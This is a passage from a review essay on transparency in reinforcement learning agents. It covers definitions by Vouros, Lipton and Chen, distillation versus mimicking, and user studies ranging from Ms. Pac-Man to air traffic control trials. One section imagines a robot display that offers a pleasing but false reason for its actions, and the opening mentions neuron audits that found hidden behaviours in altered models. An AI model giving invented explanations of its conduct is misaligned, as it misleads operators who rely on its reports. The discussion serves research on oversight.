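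Later studies support Cammarata's view of individual neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, finds that neurons can be described concisely and that their activity can be predicted. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by Anthropic fellows, reports compatible results. Neurons rarely contributed two unrelated concepts at once, and examining them helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. Single neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the task.

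Understanding how the parts combine looks harder. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of a model in use at each step, its prediction error rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous post (inneratom-ai, 2026), repeated the test on 23 models, allowing the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needs about twenty times as many. Someone tracing how it produced one word fragment would therefore have about twenty times as many parts to fit together, even if every part had a clear label.

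If Lindsey's team is right about what is practical, buyers and regulators cannot yet demand this kind of transparency from the largest models, but they could still ask narrower questions about mechanism, such as whether a model internally represents that it is being tested. If Cammarata is right, full accounts are worth pursuing again, and researchers can start from the network's own neurons. They would then have to extend the work that Taufeeque and colleagues partly completed for DRC to large models such as Qwen3-32B, which has about 25,000 times as many parameters.

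It is reasonable to ask for a complete account of a small agent such as the corridor network, which has 4,482 parameters. However, Filan requires only that developers be able to read the account, and pages of pseudocode would not help an operator who has to decide in seconds.

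## Transparency as explanation that works where the agent is used

An operator with seconds to decide needs an explanation shorter than pseudocode, and Vouros's review of explainable deep reinforcement learning makes this need part of what "transparency" means. The review prioritizes the operator and was partly funded by TAPAS, a European project on explainable automation in air traffic management. On this view, judging whether an agent is transparent requires examining the agent and knowing who will use it, how long that person has to decide, and what they are allowed to see.

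### Content, presentation and setting

Vouros gives three words separate jobs:

- Interpretability is the ability to supply the content of an explanation, which comes from an interpretable model such as a decision tree.
- Explainability is the ability to present that content to someone, for example as a sentence or a chart.
- Transparency is the ability to generate explanations that people can understand where the system is in use, within the constraints of that domain.

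The constraints include time, privacy and security. A long explanation that repeats details the operator already knows can fail simply because it takes too much time, even if it is correct.

Vouros also says what kind of understanding counts. Operators should be able to give the agent's reasons and predict what it will do in other circumstances, without asking where the numbers come from. In Vouros's notation, an explanation should improve this probability in the operator's mind:

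P(σ | f(θ), f(φ); E)

Here σ is a response by the agent, which can be a single action, part of a trajectory, or a skill such as "go and recharge". θ and φ are the parameters of the policy and the objective, and E is the environment. The function f gives what the operator sees of each. The expression is the probability the operator assigns to a response, given what they know about the agent's abilities, preferences and aims.

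Before any explanation, the operator of the corridor robot might think it unlikely to turn left when the parcel is on the right. After a good explanation, they would expect it to turn left with 2 units of charge and right with 8, even though nobody has told them about the 8-unit case.

### From the network to the operator's display

Three components connect the agent to the person in Vouros's architecture. With the network installed in the corridor robot, they could work like this:

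1. The function f is a window on the agent's internals. It can return raw weights, Q-values, the importance of each input, or rollouts, which are simulated runs of the policy. Here it returns a rollout from the starting position, with two steps left, a recharge and five steps right.
2. The interpretable model, c, provides content that a person can reason about. Here it is the recharging rule, which engineers have fitted to the network's moves. At the start, the rule gives "2 units are fewer than 3 steps, so recharge".
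3. The explanation logic, ε, selects from this content and presents it. It drops the rule and the individual moves, and the display reads "Going to recharge first, delivery on step 7".

A developer would need a different selection from the same material, namely the rule itself and the 2 combinations in which the network departs from it. For example, when the parcel is 4 steps away, the network might wrongly set off for it with 3 units and needlessly recharge with 4. To show this to the developer, the engineers would change ε and leave c as it is.

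Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, make a similar distinction between what to explain and how to explain it. They found almost no research on tone, approach or style of interaction.

A later experiment suggests that the way an explanation is presented matters even when its content stays the same. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, had 38 people play the cooking game Overcooked-AI with a trained agent. At every time step, the agent's high-level policy picks one of twelve subtasks, such as "pick up onion from dispenser", and a low-level policy carries it out. The chosen subtask is therefore readable and also drives the agent's behaviour.

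In a pilot, people could not keep up with an explanation at every step, so Fernandes and Sardinha added triggers that let through only explanations relevant to coordination. Some participants then read the explanations, some heard them, and some got none. Spoken explanations weakened the bond participants felt with the agent, but written ones did not. The researchers suspect that a voice leads people to expect a partner, which this agent cannot be because it only reacts to the current situation.

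Many of the methods that Vouros reviews lack one of the components of transparency. Several learn a decision tree but propose no way of presenting it. HIGHLIGHTS shows people video clips of moments when a wrong action would hurt the agent's performance most, but it doesn't build an interpretable model. AI-Interpret has all the components. It turns a policy into logical rules and the rules into flowcharts, and people who used the flowcharts made better decisions in planning tasks.

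### Why inspection is not enough

Vouros adapts a list of explanation problems from research on classifiers. The adapted list has separate entries for the policy and the objective because a person can know one without the other.

| Problem | What a solution provides | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Policy explanation | An account of the whole policy | "Recharges if it has fewer units than steps to the parcel" |
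| Objectives explanation | An account of what the agent is trying to achieve | "10 for a delivery, −20 for a step on an empty battery" |
| Outcome explanation | An account of one response in one state | "2 units will not cover 3 steps" |
| Model inspection | A view of the agent's internal elements | A chart of the 128 hidden units at the start |
| Interpretable box design | A readable model, in place of the opaque one or trained from it | The rule, installed or fitted |

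Inspection needs only f and a way to display the result. The chart of hidden units could be perfectly accurate, and an engineer could use it to find units that never respond. But the engineer could not learn from it why the robot turned left, what it would do with 3 units, or what the designer rewarded. Answering those questions would require building an interpretable model from the material, which inspection does not do.

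The size of this step depends on the network. The one-unit corridor network described earlier subtracts battery from distance, so anyone who inspects its two weights has practically read the policy. Vouros allows for such cases by writing that inspection does not "necessarily" reveal an understanding of the agent, though inspecting a network with 4,482 parameters almost certainly would not.

An objective can be directly readable in the same way. Vouros gives the example of a reward that is a weighted sum of features. The corridor reward is 10 times "delivered" minus 20 times "stepped on an empty battery", and people can read it because both features are plain facts. If the designer replaced them with complicated functions of sensor readings, a reader would learn much less from the weights.

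### Distillation and mimicking

Vouros distinguishes two ways to use an existing opaque agent to train a readable model. In distillation, engineers transform parts of the agent's own models into a readable form. For the corridor network, they would work from its weights or hidden units. In mimicking, they record how the agent behaves in its environment and fit a readable model to the records, so for the corridor network they would need only a log of battery, distance and moves.

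Vouros admits that the literature does not clearly separate mimicking from distillation. The definition of mimicking blurs the line further by letting engineers consult the agent's action values. VIPER would therefore count as mimicking, even though it uses Q-values to decide which records to sample. One paper has "distilling" in its title, but both the paper and Vouros class its method as mimicking.

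*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) presents a purer case of mimicking, a method that needs no access to the agent's program, internal state or reward. An observer chooses a few plain descriptions of situations, sorts the agent's recorded behaviour into them, and counts how often the agent takes each action in each kind of situation and where that action leads. The result is a graph whose nodes are situations and whose links carry probabilities.

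The choice of descriptions affects the explanation. Suppose an observer sees the corridor network respond once to each of the 55 combinations and sorts them by whether the battery covers the distance to the parcel. The network recharges in 14 of the 15 cases where the battery does not cover the distance and in 1 of the 40 where it does. Another observer sorts them by whether the battery is below 3 units. The network recharges in 12 of the 15 cases below that level and in 3 of the other 40. "It recharges when the battery is low" is simpler, but it is wrong in 6 cases, compared with 2 for the distance rule.

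Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues expect this kind of conflict between how reliable an explanation is and how easily people can understand it. Their method includes a setting that trades one for the other.

Which approach is possible often depends on access to the agent's network. A warehouse whose supplier keeps the network secret can use its own logs to train a model that mimics the robot, but it cannot distil the network. Vouros warns that mimicking adds a layer, which may reduce accuracy, and that the copy may not follow the agent's control logic. The review found relatively few distillation methods and calls for more.

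### Lipton's order reversed

Lipton treats transparency as a way to achieve interpretability, because people who can follow how a model works can interpret it. Vouros instead treats interpretability as one part of transparency. The interpretable model supplies content, and the system is transparent only if it presents this content in a way that works for the people who use it.

Lipton and Vouros would therefore classify the corridor robots differently. If the engineers install the recharging rule but give the operator no display, the robot is transparent by Lipton's definition but only interpretable by Vouros's. If they install the network with a display driven by the fitted rule, Lipton would class the display as post-hoc interpretability. Vouros could call this robot transparent if the display is accurate and the operator can use it in time.

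Vouros changes an established term to keep interpretability and transparency apart. An earlier survey of classifiers called the construction of readable models "transparent box design". Vouros calls it "interpretable box design" and explains in a footnote that he reserves "transparent" for the practical side of giving explanations. Even so, Vouros describes the definition of transparency as close to the first principle of *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the 2021 paper by Rudin and others, which uses that principle to define interpretability.

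The reversal changes who can check a claim of transparency. Anyone with the model and enough time can apply Lipton's first two levels. Applying Vouros's definition also requires users and a setting, so the answer can differ between sites. An operator who watches one corridor robot may read every message, while one who watches forty may miss most of them. A manufacturer therefore could not certify the robot as transparent for all buyers with a single test.

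This definition was a proposal rather than a report of how researchers used the word "transparency". In 2023, Vouros found that most work aimed at transparency treated it as another name for interpretability. None of the reviewed studies with human participants had tested explanations on operators in a realistic setting.

### What the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

Human factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, had already linked transparency to the operator. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, defines it as a quality of an interface. Iyer and colleagues later adopted this definition for their *Ms. Pac-Man* agent.

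Chen and colleagues start from situation awareness, a person's knowledge of a changing environment. In Endsley's 1995 theory, a person first perceives what is there, then comprehends what it means, and finally projects what will happen next. Chen and colleagues turn these stages into three levels of information about the agent.

| Level | What the interface provides | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
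| 1 | The agent's state, goals and proposed actions | "Battery at 2 units. Going to the charger." |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considers | "The parcel is 3 steps away, too far for 2 units." |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes, the chance of success, and uncertainty | "Delivery on step 7, unless a step uses more than 1 unit." |

In Endsley's theory each stage builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues do not think an interface always needs all three levels. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, as in "Going to recharge first, delivery on step 7." More information means more reading, so they recommend that the system work out the chance of success for the operator.

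*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) lists this model and a framework by Lyons as the two main approaches to agent transparency. Lyons's framework includes what the agent believes about the operator and who is responsible for which task. If the corridor robot had a model of its operator, it would, under this framework, reveal for instance that it expects the operator to keep the path to the charger clear. Chen's three levels remain in use. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) combines transparency levels with choices about how abstractly to describe the task and which medium to use.

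Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested the levels separately in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*. They had 48 people watch a robot collect materials for a house in the game *Minecraft*. Every two minutes they stopped the game and asked what the robot was doing, which features its policy considered, what it would do next, and what it would do if its inputs changed. Explanations helped at the higher levels but made no significant difference at level 1, since viewers could already see the robot's screen. The researchers had written the robot's policy by hand as small decision trees, so the study did not test whether such explanations can be obtained from a learned agent.

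That is the harder part in reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues specify what information an operator should receive, and Vouros specifies the components that must produce it, but a learned policy may not contain all of that information. Fernandes and Sardinha's agent can truthfully report its current subtask, which is level 1. It picks that subtask based on the present situation, without a plan or a record of the alternatives, and may pick another at the next step.

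The corridor network makes no forecast either. "Delivery on step 7" comes from a rollout, so it is only as accurate as the simulator. By contrast, researchers could read the Sokoban network's planned moves from its internal activity, so an interface for that agent could take part of level 3 from the agent itself.

### A pleasing but false explanation

Suppose the corridor is empty, but its display reads "Avoiding a busy stretch, delivery on step 7" whenever the robot heads for the charger. The message still seems to satisfy Vouros's definition, as an explanation that people can understand within the constraints of the site. The operator understands it at a glance and rightly leaves the robot alone, and it reveals nothing about the design.

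Operators may be slow to notice when an explanation is misleading. Sakai and Nagai write that people commonly believe robots do not lie, and that explanations can persuade or distract as well as inform. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add that the most interpretable account of a complex model might be simplified and potentially misleading.

Vouros responds by requiring, alongside the definition, that explanations be accurate as well as suited to their purpose and setting. Besides predictive accuracy, which concerns how good the agent's own decisions are, Vouros requires descriptive accuracy, which means the interpretable model and the explanation logic must find and present "the exact models' elements affecting agent's responses". The message about a busy stretch fails this requirement because the network has no input for traffic. An interpretable model that is separate from the agent must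 reproduce the agent's responses and identify the features that affect them.

This rules out invented reasons only if readers take the definition together with the requirements. A warehouse that copied only the one-sentence definition into a contract would have a weak case against the supplier of the false message.

True messages can also mislead, because the explanation logic has to leave most things out. An operator who keeps reading "Going to recharge first" will probably assume that the robot recharges only when it must. But with 4 units and the parcel 4 steps away, it recharges unnecessarily, and the message is still true. Asking the operator to predict what the robot will do in situations nobody has explained would reveal the misunderstanding. Vouros wants explanations to produce the kind of understanding this tests. The test would also reveal a misunderstanding about the busy stretch,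 which the operator would expect even a fully charged robot to avoid.

Chen and colleagues want operators to accept an agent's decisions when it is right and override them when it is wrong. They do not expect transparency to raise trust, because an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. Asking operators whether they trust the agent would therefore be a poor test of transparency.

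*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment in which a software agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes to people guiding a convoy. One group received only the recommendation, a second also got a reason, such as dense fog, and a third got the reason and the age of the information. The second group performed best and was the least complacent, but the other two reported more trust.

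Even a test of predictions cannot detect every false explanation. An operator using a fitted rule that matched the network in all 55 combinations would pass, even if the network calculated its moves differently. The rule would then lack descriptive accuracy, and an engineer with only the logs could not tell.

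## Whether seeing more of the agent helps people understand it

Rudin and Filan want people to be able to see how a model reaches its decisions. Vouros would show an operator only a short selection that fits the constraints of the work. Both views make assumptions about how people use the information they get, and researchers have tested some of these assumptions in experiments. How well the results support transparency depends on what the researchers measured.

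### Four outcomes

| Outcome | How researchers can measure it | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Ask people to predict the agent's actions in new situations, or to name its goal | The operator expects the robot to turn left with 2 units and right with 8 |
| Trust | Ask people how far they would rely on the agent | The operator rates the robot 4 out of 5 for reliability |
| Acceptance | Count how often people follow the agent's advice or leave it alone | The operator lets the robot walk to the charger |
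| Performance | Record how good the joint result is | The parcel arrives and the robot does not run out of charge |

A person can do well on one outcome and badly on another. An operator who never interferes with the corridor network has perfect acceptance and performs well in most situations. But when the robot has 3 units of charge and the parcel is 4 steps away, the network wrongly sends it towards the parcel, and this operator loses the robot. A second operator, who has learned the recharging rule, expects the robot to turn left. When it goes right, they can turn it round after one step, while its last 2 units will still take it to the charger, so they perform better than the first operator despite accepting less.

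### Predicting the agent

The largest test of understanding used a simple prediction model instead of an agent. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices using a model that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Some participants saw the weights and others did not, and the model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. All the groups saw the same prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in their behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

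In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict before they saw its answer. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed most accurately. People who saw all eight weights guessed worst, worse even than those who saw no weights. Seeing the weights therefore helped only when there were few of them, which fits Lipton's warning that no type of model is transparent in itself.

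Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, tested descriptions of a whole policy. They had 231 people watch a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. Participants saw four eight-second clips and chose from five options what the car would do next. They then answered the same questions with one of four descriptions of the car's policy: a decision tree, a program made of if-else statements, text generated from a template, or a simplified and indented version of that text. All four descriptions came from the same tree.

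The tree worked better than either text. In the researchers' statistical model, people with the tree answered about 1.1 more of the four questions correctly than people with the basic text, and about 1.3 more than people with the simplified text. However, people with little computer science experience gained relatively more from the simplified text. No group answered the questions a second time without a description, so the study can rank the formats but cannot show how much of the improvement came from practice.

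Paleja and colleagues found a similar advantage for trees in the *Minecraft* study described earlier. A short status message, such as the robot's current task, helped viewers understand what the robot was doing. Only the tree, which also showed the conditions behind each choice, made them significantly better at predicting the robot's next moves. These trees had just four leaves, so the result is weak evidence about trees with hundreds.

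Saliency maps have done less well. Iyer and colleagues had their 40 participants predict Pac-Man's next move in ten clips. After each clip, half of the participants saw object saliency maps of the last moments and the other half saw ordinary screenshots. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, a difference that was not significant. This is only weak evidence that the maps are useless. If the spreads given in the paper are standard deviations, the results are compatible with anything from a disadvantage of about 6 percentage points to an advantage of about 9. The maps also replaced the screenshots, so the map group saw which objects influenced the network but could no longer see the walls or tell what the objects were.

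Results varied widely between clips. In one clip, Pac-Man could go left towards a cherry or continue down towards some dots. Three quarters of the screenshot group expected him to go for the cherry, as a human player might. In the map group, 60% correctly predicted that he would go down, and they pointed to the dots that the map marked as influential. In another clip, the screenshot group did better. Maps may be most useful when an agent plays differently from a person, but single clips are weak evidence for this, since comparing ten clips will probably turn up some differences between the groups by chance.

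### Recognising the goal

Someone can predict an agent's next move without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. They trained four agents to play *Ms. Pac-Man* with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every step it survived, so it learned to die quickly. One hundred people then saw explanations of individual decisions and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

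| Explanation | Correct goal | Average self-rated understanding, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did after a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the video clearly helped people do better than guessing for all four goals. The reward chart helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to die, which people identified 50.5% of the time, because it was the only agent with negative expected rewards. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that a map helps only if the viewer and the network associate the same features with the same goal. Even an accurate map could therefore point people to the wrong goal, and maps are not guaranteed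 to be accurate.

The video shows more of the agent's behaviour over time but nothing inside the network. It helped people recognise the agent's goal more than a picture of what influenced one decision did. The experiment did not test a readable policy, such as a decision tree, so it does not show whether one would have helped more than the video.

Explanations can also help people answer questions about several agents working together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared explanations that covered each agent separately with explanations that included how the agents' tasks depended on each other. Participants answered significantly more prediction questions correctly with the second kind, and the improvement held for all three types of question. The study does not show how people would have done without any explanation.

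### Feeling informed

People are poor judges of how much an explanation has taught them. In the *Ms. Pac-Man* experiment, participants rated their understanding almost equally for the video and for the sentence about the next action, although they identified the goal almost twice as often with the video. With the sentence, they were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, but only about 28% of those answers were right. An operator this confident might not ask for more information.

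In the driving study, participants' ratings also did not match their test scores. They rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, but people with the tree predicted the car's actions better. Participants found the program hardest to use, and one called it "functionally useless". Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that designers have to balance how useful an explanation is against how willing people are to use it. A warehouse that chose a display based on its operators' preferences would probably choose the text.

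None of the four formats significantly affected how much people trusted the car, so trust did not increase with understanding either. Before the test, participants in half of the conditions watched a video of the car reaching the finish line, and the rest watched it crash. Seeing the crash gave people a less favourable attitude to the system but did not significantly change their trust ratings or their ability to predict the car. Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest that a simulation with no real consequences may not have engaged people's trust. Trust did vary in the RoboLeader experiment, but the best-performing group reported the least trust.

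People's ratings of explanations sometimes match how well the explanations help them. In the 2025 study of agents working together, people preferred the explanations that helped them answer correctly. But researchers can discover such agreement only by measuring both preference and accuracy. The human study in *ReShap*, the 2026 method that fits trees to Atari agents, measures the two separately. In one task, people use the printed policy to work out which action the agent would take. In the other, they watch pairs of clips, one with the original policy and one with the readable policy, and rate how much they trust each agent's decisions. The paper calls the second task "trust calibration", but to show whether trust is well calibrated, researchers would also have to compare the ratings with how often each agent makes good decisions.

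### Catching the model's mistakes

Rudin argues that readable models help people notice when a model has left something out. In the apartment experiments, however, people with no special training were less likely to notice this when the model was readable.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. The researchers therefore included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. All participants could see the number of bedrooms, and those who saw the model's weights could also see how much each bathroom added to the price. Yet in the first two experiments, with 1,250 and 750 people, participants who saw the weights corrected the model less than those who did not.

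Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. One was information overload, in which people studying the weights don't notice that the apartment is unusual. The other was anchoring, because participants had to guess the model's prediction before estimating the price themselves. People who understood the model guessed its high price correctly, which may have pulled their own estimates up.

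The last two experiments helped to separate these explanations. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned that they would see a model. Seeing the weights then made no significant difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes. In the fourth, the researchers no longer asked people to guess the model's prediction, so that guess could not act as an anchor. Without a warning, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less. When a message warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference essentially disappeared. This supports the overload explanation, although the experiment did not directly measure where people were looking.

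Understanding a model also did not lead people to make better use of its advice. On ordinary apartments, participants with a model estimated prices better than those without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions. People who saw the simple model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. They did say they were slightly more confident in the predictions in the first experiment, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not appear in the second.

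These results count against the claim that readable models automatically lead to better decisions, but they are a weaker objection to using such models in development. The researchers designed the misleading apartment by reading the model's weights and looking for cases where it would fail, just as Delfosse and colleagues found the weakness of their *Pong* agent by reading its tree. Someone with time to look for a model's faults is in a different position from someone who has to produce one estimate after another.

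It is uncertain how far the results apply to operators. The participants were members of the public who used the model for at most 22 apartments, while a controller or warehouse worker would use the same system for months. Operators would also see a sequence of actions, and an unusual action may be easier to notice than an unusual price. The remedies that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest are still worth trying with an agent: warning people about unusual cases, having them make their own estimate first, and hiding the model's internals until someone asks for them.

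### Working beside an agent

Reading an explanation takes time, which a spectator can spare more easily than a teammate. Paleja and colleagues therefore ran a second *Minecraft* study in which 30 people each built a house with a robot as fast as they could. The robot gathered and crafted materials, and the person did the building. Each participant worked once without an explanation, once with a short status text, and once with the robot's decision tree on the screen. Participants believed they were working with three different robots, but all three had the same program.

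The effect depended on how well people played. The researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices by how long each had taken to build a house alone. Novices finished significantly faster with the status text than without an explanation, but the tree did not help them. Experts were slower with explanations, especially when the display showed the robot's guesses about what they were doing as well as how it chose its own actions.

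Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already anticipate a robot designed to cooperate, so reading the tree took effort but taught them little. The same tree had improved predictions in the first study, where people only watched. But the two studies had different participants, and the second did not test what people understood while building, so it does not show whether the experts understood the tree and found it useless or gave up on reading it.

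The groups are also small, and the researchers divided participants into experts and novices after looking at the data. All participants were aged 18 to 23 and had at least 20 hours of experience with the game, so even the "novices" knew the controls. The finding needs to be replicated with groups fixed in advance.

Both groups rated the robot with a tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without an explanation. Those who saw only the robot's own policy also trusted the robot more when it had the tree. A manufacturer that relied on these ratings would show the tree to every user, even though it slowed experts down.

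### What Spanish air traffic staff wanted

Air traffic control is closer to the setting Vouros has in mind. TAPAS, the European project that partly funded Vouros's review, tested two prototypes with Spanish operational staff in the early 2020s. Valle, Lema and colleagues describe the trials in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*. The prototypes supported different jobs and gave different amounts of explanation.

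The first system plans air traffic and sets delays the day before the flights. It looks for hotspots, where the expected number of flights exceeds 110% of the capacity of a sector of airspace. Each flight is an agent, and in every ten-minute step of a simulated day, a deep Q-network decides whether to hold the flight on the ground for up to ten more minutes. A decision tree trained to imitate the network supplies the explanation, including arguments for the chosen delay and for an alternative. Operators could use a second screen to follow how the solution developed at each step, or inspect the tree for a single flight.

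The operators tried the system over three days, the first for training, on traffic from some of the busiest days of 2019 in the airspace around Madrid. They considered the explanations appropriate and said the tool helped them keep track of the situation. But they found that it showed too much and that the explanations were sometimes hard to find. They said they would not look up, while on duty, the steps the algorithm took to reach its solution, though they thought this would probably be useful for training and certification.

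The system also explained delays flight by flight, whereas the operators manage sectors. They asked for the effect on each sector, the number of flights affected and the delay saved. This information mattered most when they had to approve a plan. The system solved all the hotspots together, so an operator who disliked one part of the plan had to accept or reject all of it.

**Resolving conflicts.** The second system helps controllers on the day itself. It projects flights ten minutes ahead and looks for pairs that would come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. Another reinforcement learning agent then proposes a change of altitude, course or speed, or a direct flight to a later point on the route. The system had no component to explain the agent's choices. A table showed which aircraft were in conflict, when they would be closest, how severe the conflict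 was, and which actions were most likely to solve it.

The controllers said this was enough. They already knew the airspace and often had little time, so more information would not necessarily have changed their understanding. Most wanted even less on the screen: the aircraft, the time to the conflict, the smallest distance, the best solution, and when the flight should return to its route. They preferred to see one solution first, with the option to look for others. They tended to accept solutions they would not have chosen themselves, as long as these solved the conflict.

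Valle and colleagues say that this system offers transparency rather than explanations, because it shows the situation it foresees. This meaning of transparency is looser than Vouros's definition, which requires an explanation, although Vouros co-wrote the paper.

Operators wanted detail in training but not on duty, because they lacked the time to study it while working and had little need to look at it again once they understood the system's approach. Some also pointed to CASA, an algorithm that European flow managers already use to allocate delays. It is a black box to them, but they trust it because it works. Valle and colleagues conclude that seeing the effect of a proposed solution was more valuable to users than an explanation of where it came from.

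The trials are good evidence of what these operators wanted, but much weaker evidence of what would help them. The paper doesn't report how many people took part, and its results come from questionnaires, debriefings and observers who watched the operators work. No group did the same job with and without explanations, so the difference between the two systems could come from the job, the deadline or the design. The controllers who found the conflict table sufficient had no explanation of the agent's choices to compare it with. The *Ms. Pac-Man* experiment also shows that people can feel they understand an agent when they don't.

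In the only test of performance, Valle and colleagues made the conflict system malfunction while it was acting on its own, and the controller noticed and took over in every run. They had expected this because the controllers were well trained. The controllers worried that after years of only monitoring they might lose the skill to step in, which a three-day trial is too short to test.

### Advice that fits the controller's own style

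A second European project, MAHALO, varied transparency directly. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, summarise two simulator studies in two countries, with 35 controllers according to the abstract and 36 according to the text. The controllers first resolved conflicts themselves, and the researchers used their decisions to train the system. The controllers then received advice that varied in two ways:

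- Fit: the advice followed the controller's own style, the average style of the group, or what the system calculated as the best solution.
- Transparency: the display showed the advice as simple lines, as a diagram of the possible solutions and their limits, or as the diagram with an explanatory text.

Air traffic controllers responded more positively to advice that came close to the distance they personally like to keep between aircraft. Advice based on the group's average style brought no such benefit. Making the displays more transparent by adding detail did not make controllers respond better or worse on average, but its effect depended on how closely the advice matched the controller's own preference. Controllers could more easily make that comparison when they had more information about the distance the system was aiming for.

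The display can interact with the type of advice without having a main effect on acceptance. As a hypothetical example, suppose that with simple lines, controllers accept 75% of the advice that fits their style and 65% of the advice that doesn't. With the diagram, they accept 85% and 55%. If both kinds of advice are equally common, controllers accept 70% overall with either display. The diagram still changes their decisions, because it widens the gap in acceptance between the two kinds of advice from 10 to 30 percentage points.

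Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that personalised advice with little transparency brought the greatest benefits, and that transparency is not required as long as the system is "doing the right thing". They treat acceptance as the benefit, but advice that copies a controller's habits, including bad ones, will be easy to accept. They recognise this risk when they recommend testing personalised systems against performance targets and warn against systems that only imitate the user. They also acknowledge that more transparency can reduce acceptance, because people who understand the advice can see that they disagree with it.

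When an operator is responsible for the outcome, an informed rejection can be a success if the advice was bad. The summary does not include how often controllers rejected good advice or accepted bad advice. It also omits effect sizes, so readers cannot tell whether the study could have detected a modest benefit of transparency.

A related project, ARTIMATION, tested 11 professional controllers and 10 students for about an hour each. They saw the selected solution alone, a heat map of possible solutions, or a visual story that explained the proposal. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (2023), by Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, reports that the professionals were less optimistic than the students that such pictures would improve performance. Participants considered transparency more useful for planning than for urgent tasks, which matches the comments in TAPAS.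 Some also mistakenly rejected valid solutions because they differed from their own way of solving the problem. A good explanation would have had to persuade them that an unfamiliar solution was sound.

Berning (2021), in *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, measured understanding instead of acceptance and got a more favourable result. Ten students and staff at a Dutch university answered questions about an algorithm that reroutes aircraft, using a display that revealed the algorithm's constraints and options in stages. With each stage, people explained its decisions more accurately and felt they understood it better. Starting from the possible solutions helped them recognise the algorithm's strategy, while starting from its constraints was more useful for predicting the effects of changing its settings.

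However, the test conditions were favorable. Participants had up to seven and a half minutes for a static traffic situation. They always saw the stages in order of increasing detail, so their later answers also benefited from more time with the same problem. The algorithm followed steps its designers already knew, which are easier to display than a learned policy. Berning's result and MAHALO's are compatible, since people may understand a system better without becoming more willing to follow it.

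### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies combines a learned agent, professional operators, an objective test of understanding and a record of whether the operators' decisions were right. A study using an air traffic simulator could combine all four.

Researchers would train one agent to resolve conflicts and use it in every condition, including its mistakes. They would randomly assign controllers to two kinds of training. One group would study a readable account of the policy, checked against the agent's actual behaviour. The other would spend the same time working with the agent and seeing the results of its advice. Afterwards, every controller would use three displays in random order, in both light and heavy traffic:

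1. the advice alone
2. the advice and its expected effect
3. the advice, its effect and the agent's reason

Out of 200 proposals, perhaps ten would be wrong, and another ten would be right but contrary to the controller's usual style. Mistakes have to be rare because people who expect them will check everything. The researchers would count the wrong proposals that controllers accepted and the good ones they rejected. Between sessions, controllers would predict what the agent would do in situations they had not seen, and separately rate how much they trusted it.

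The positions imply different results. If a readable policy helps people catch mistakes, the group that studied it should reject more wrong proposals without rejecting more good ones. If the TAPAS operators were right about their own needs, this benefit should appear even with the shortest display, and showing reasons while controllers are on duty should have little effect in heavy traffic. If the apartment result carries over to experts, controllers who see the agent's reasons will predict its behavior better but accept more of its mistakes. A test some months later could show whether training still helps after a long period of monitoring.

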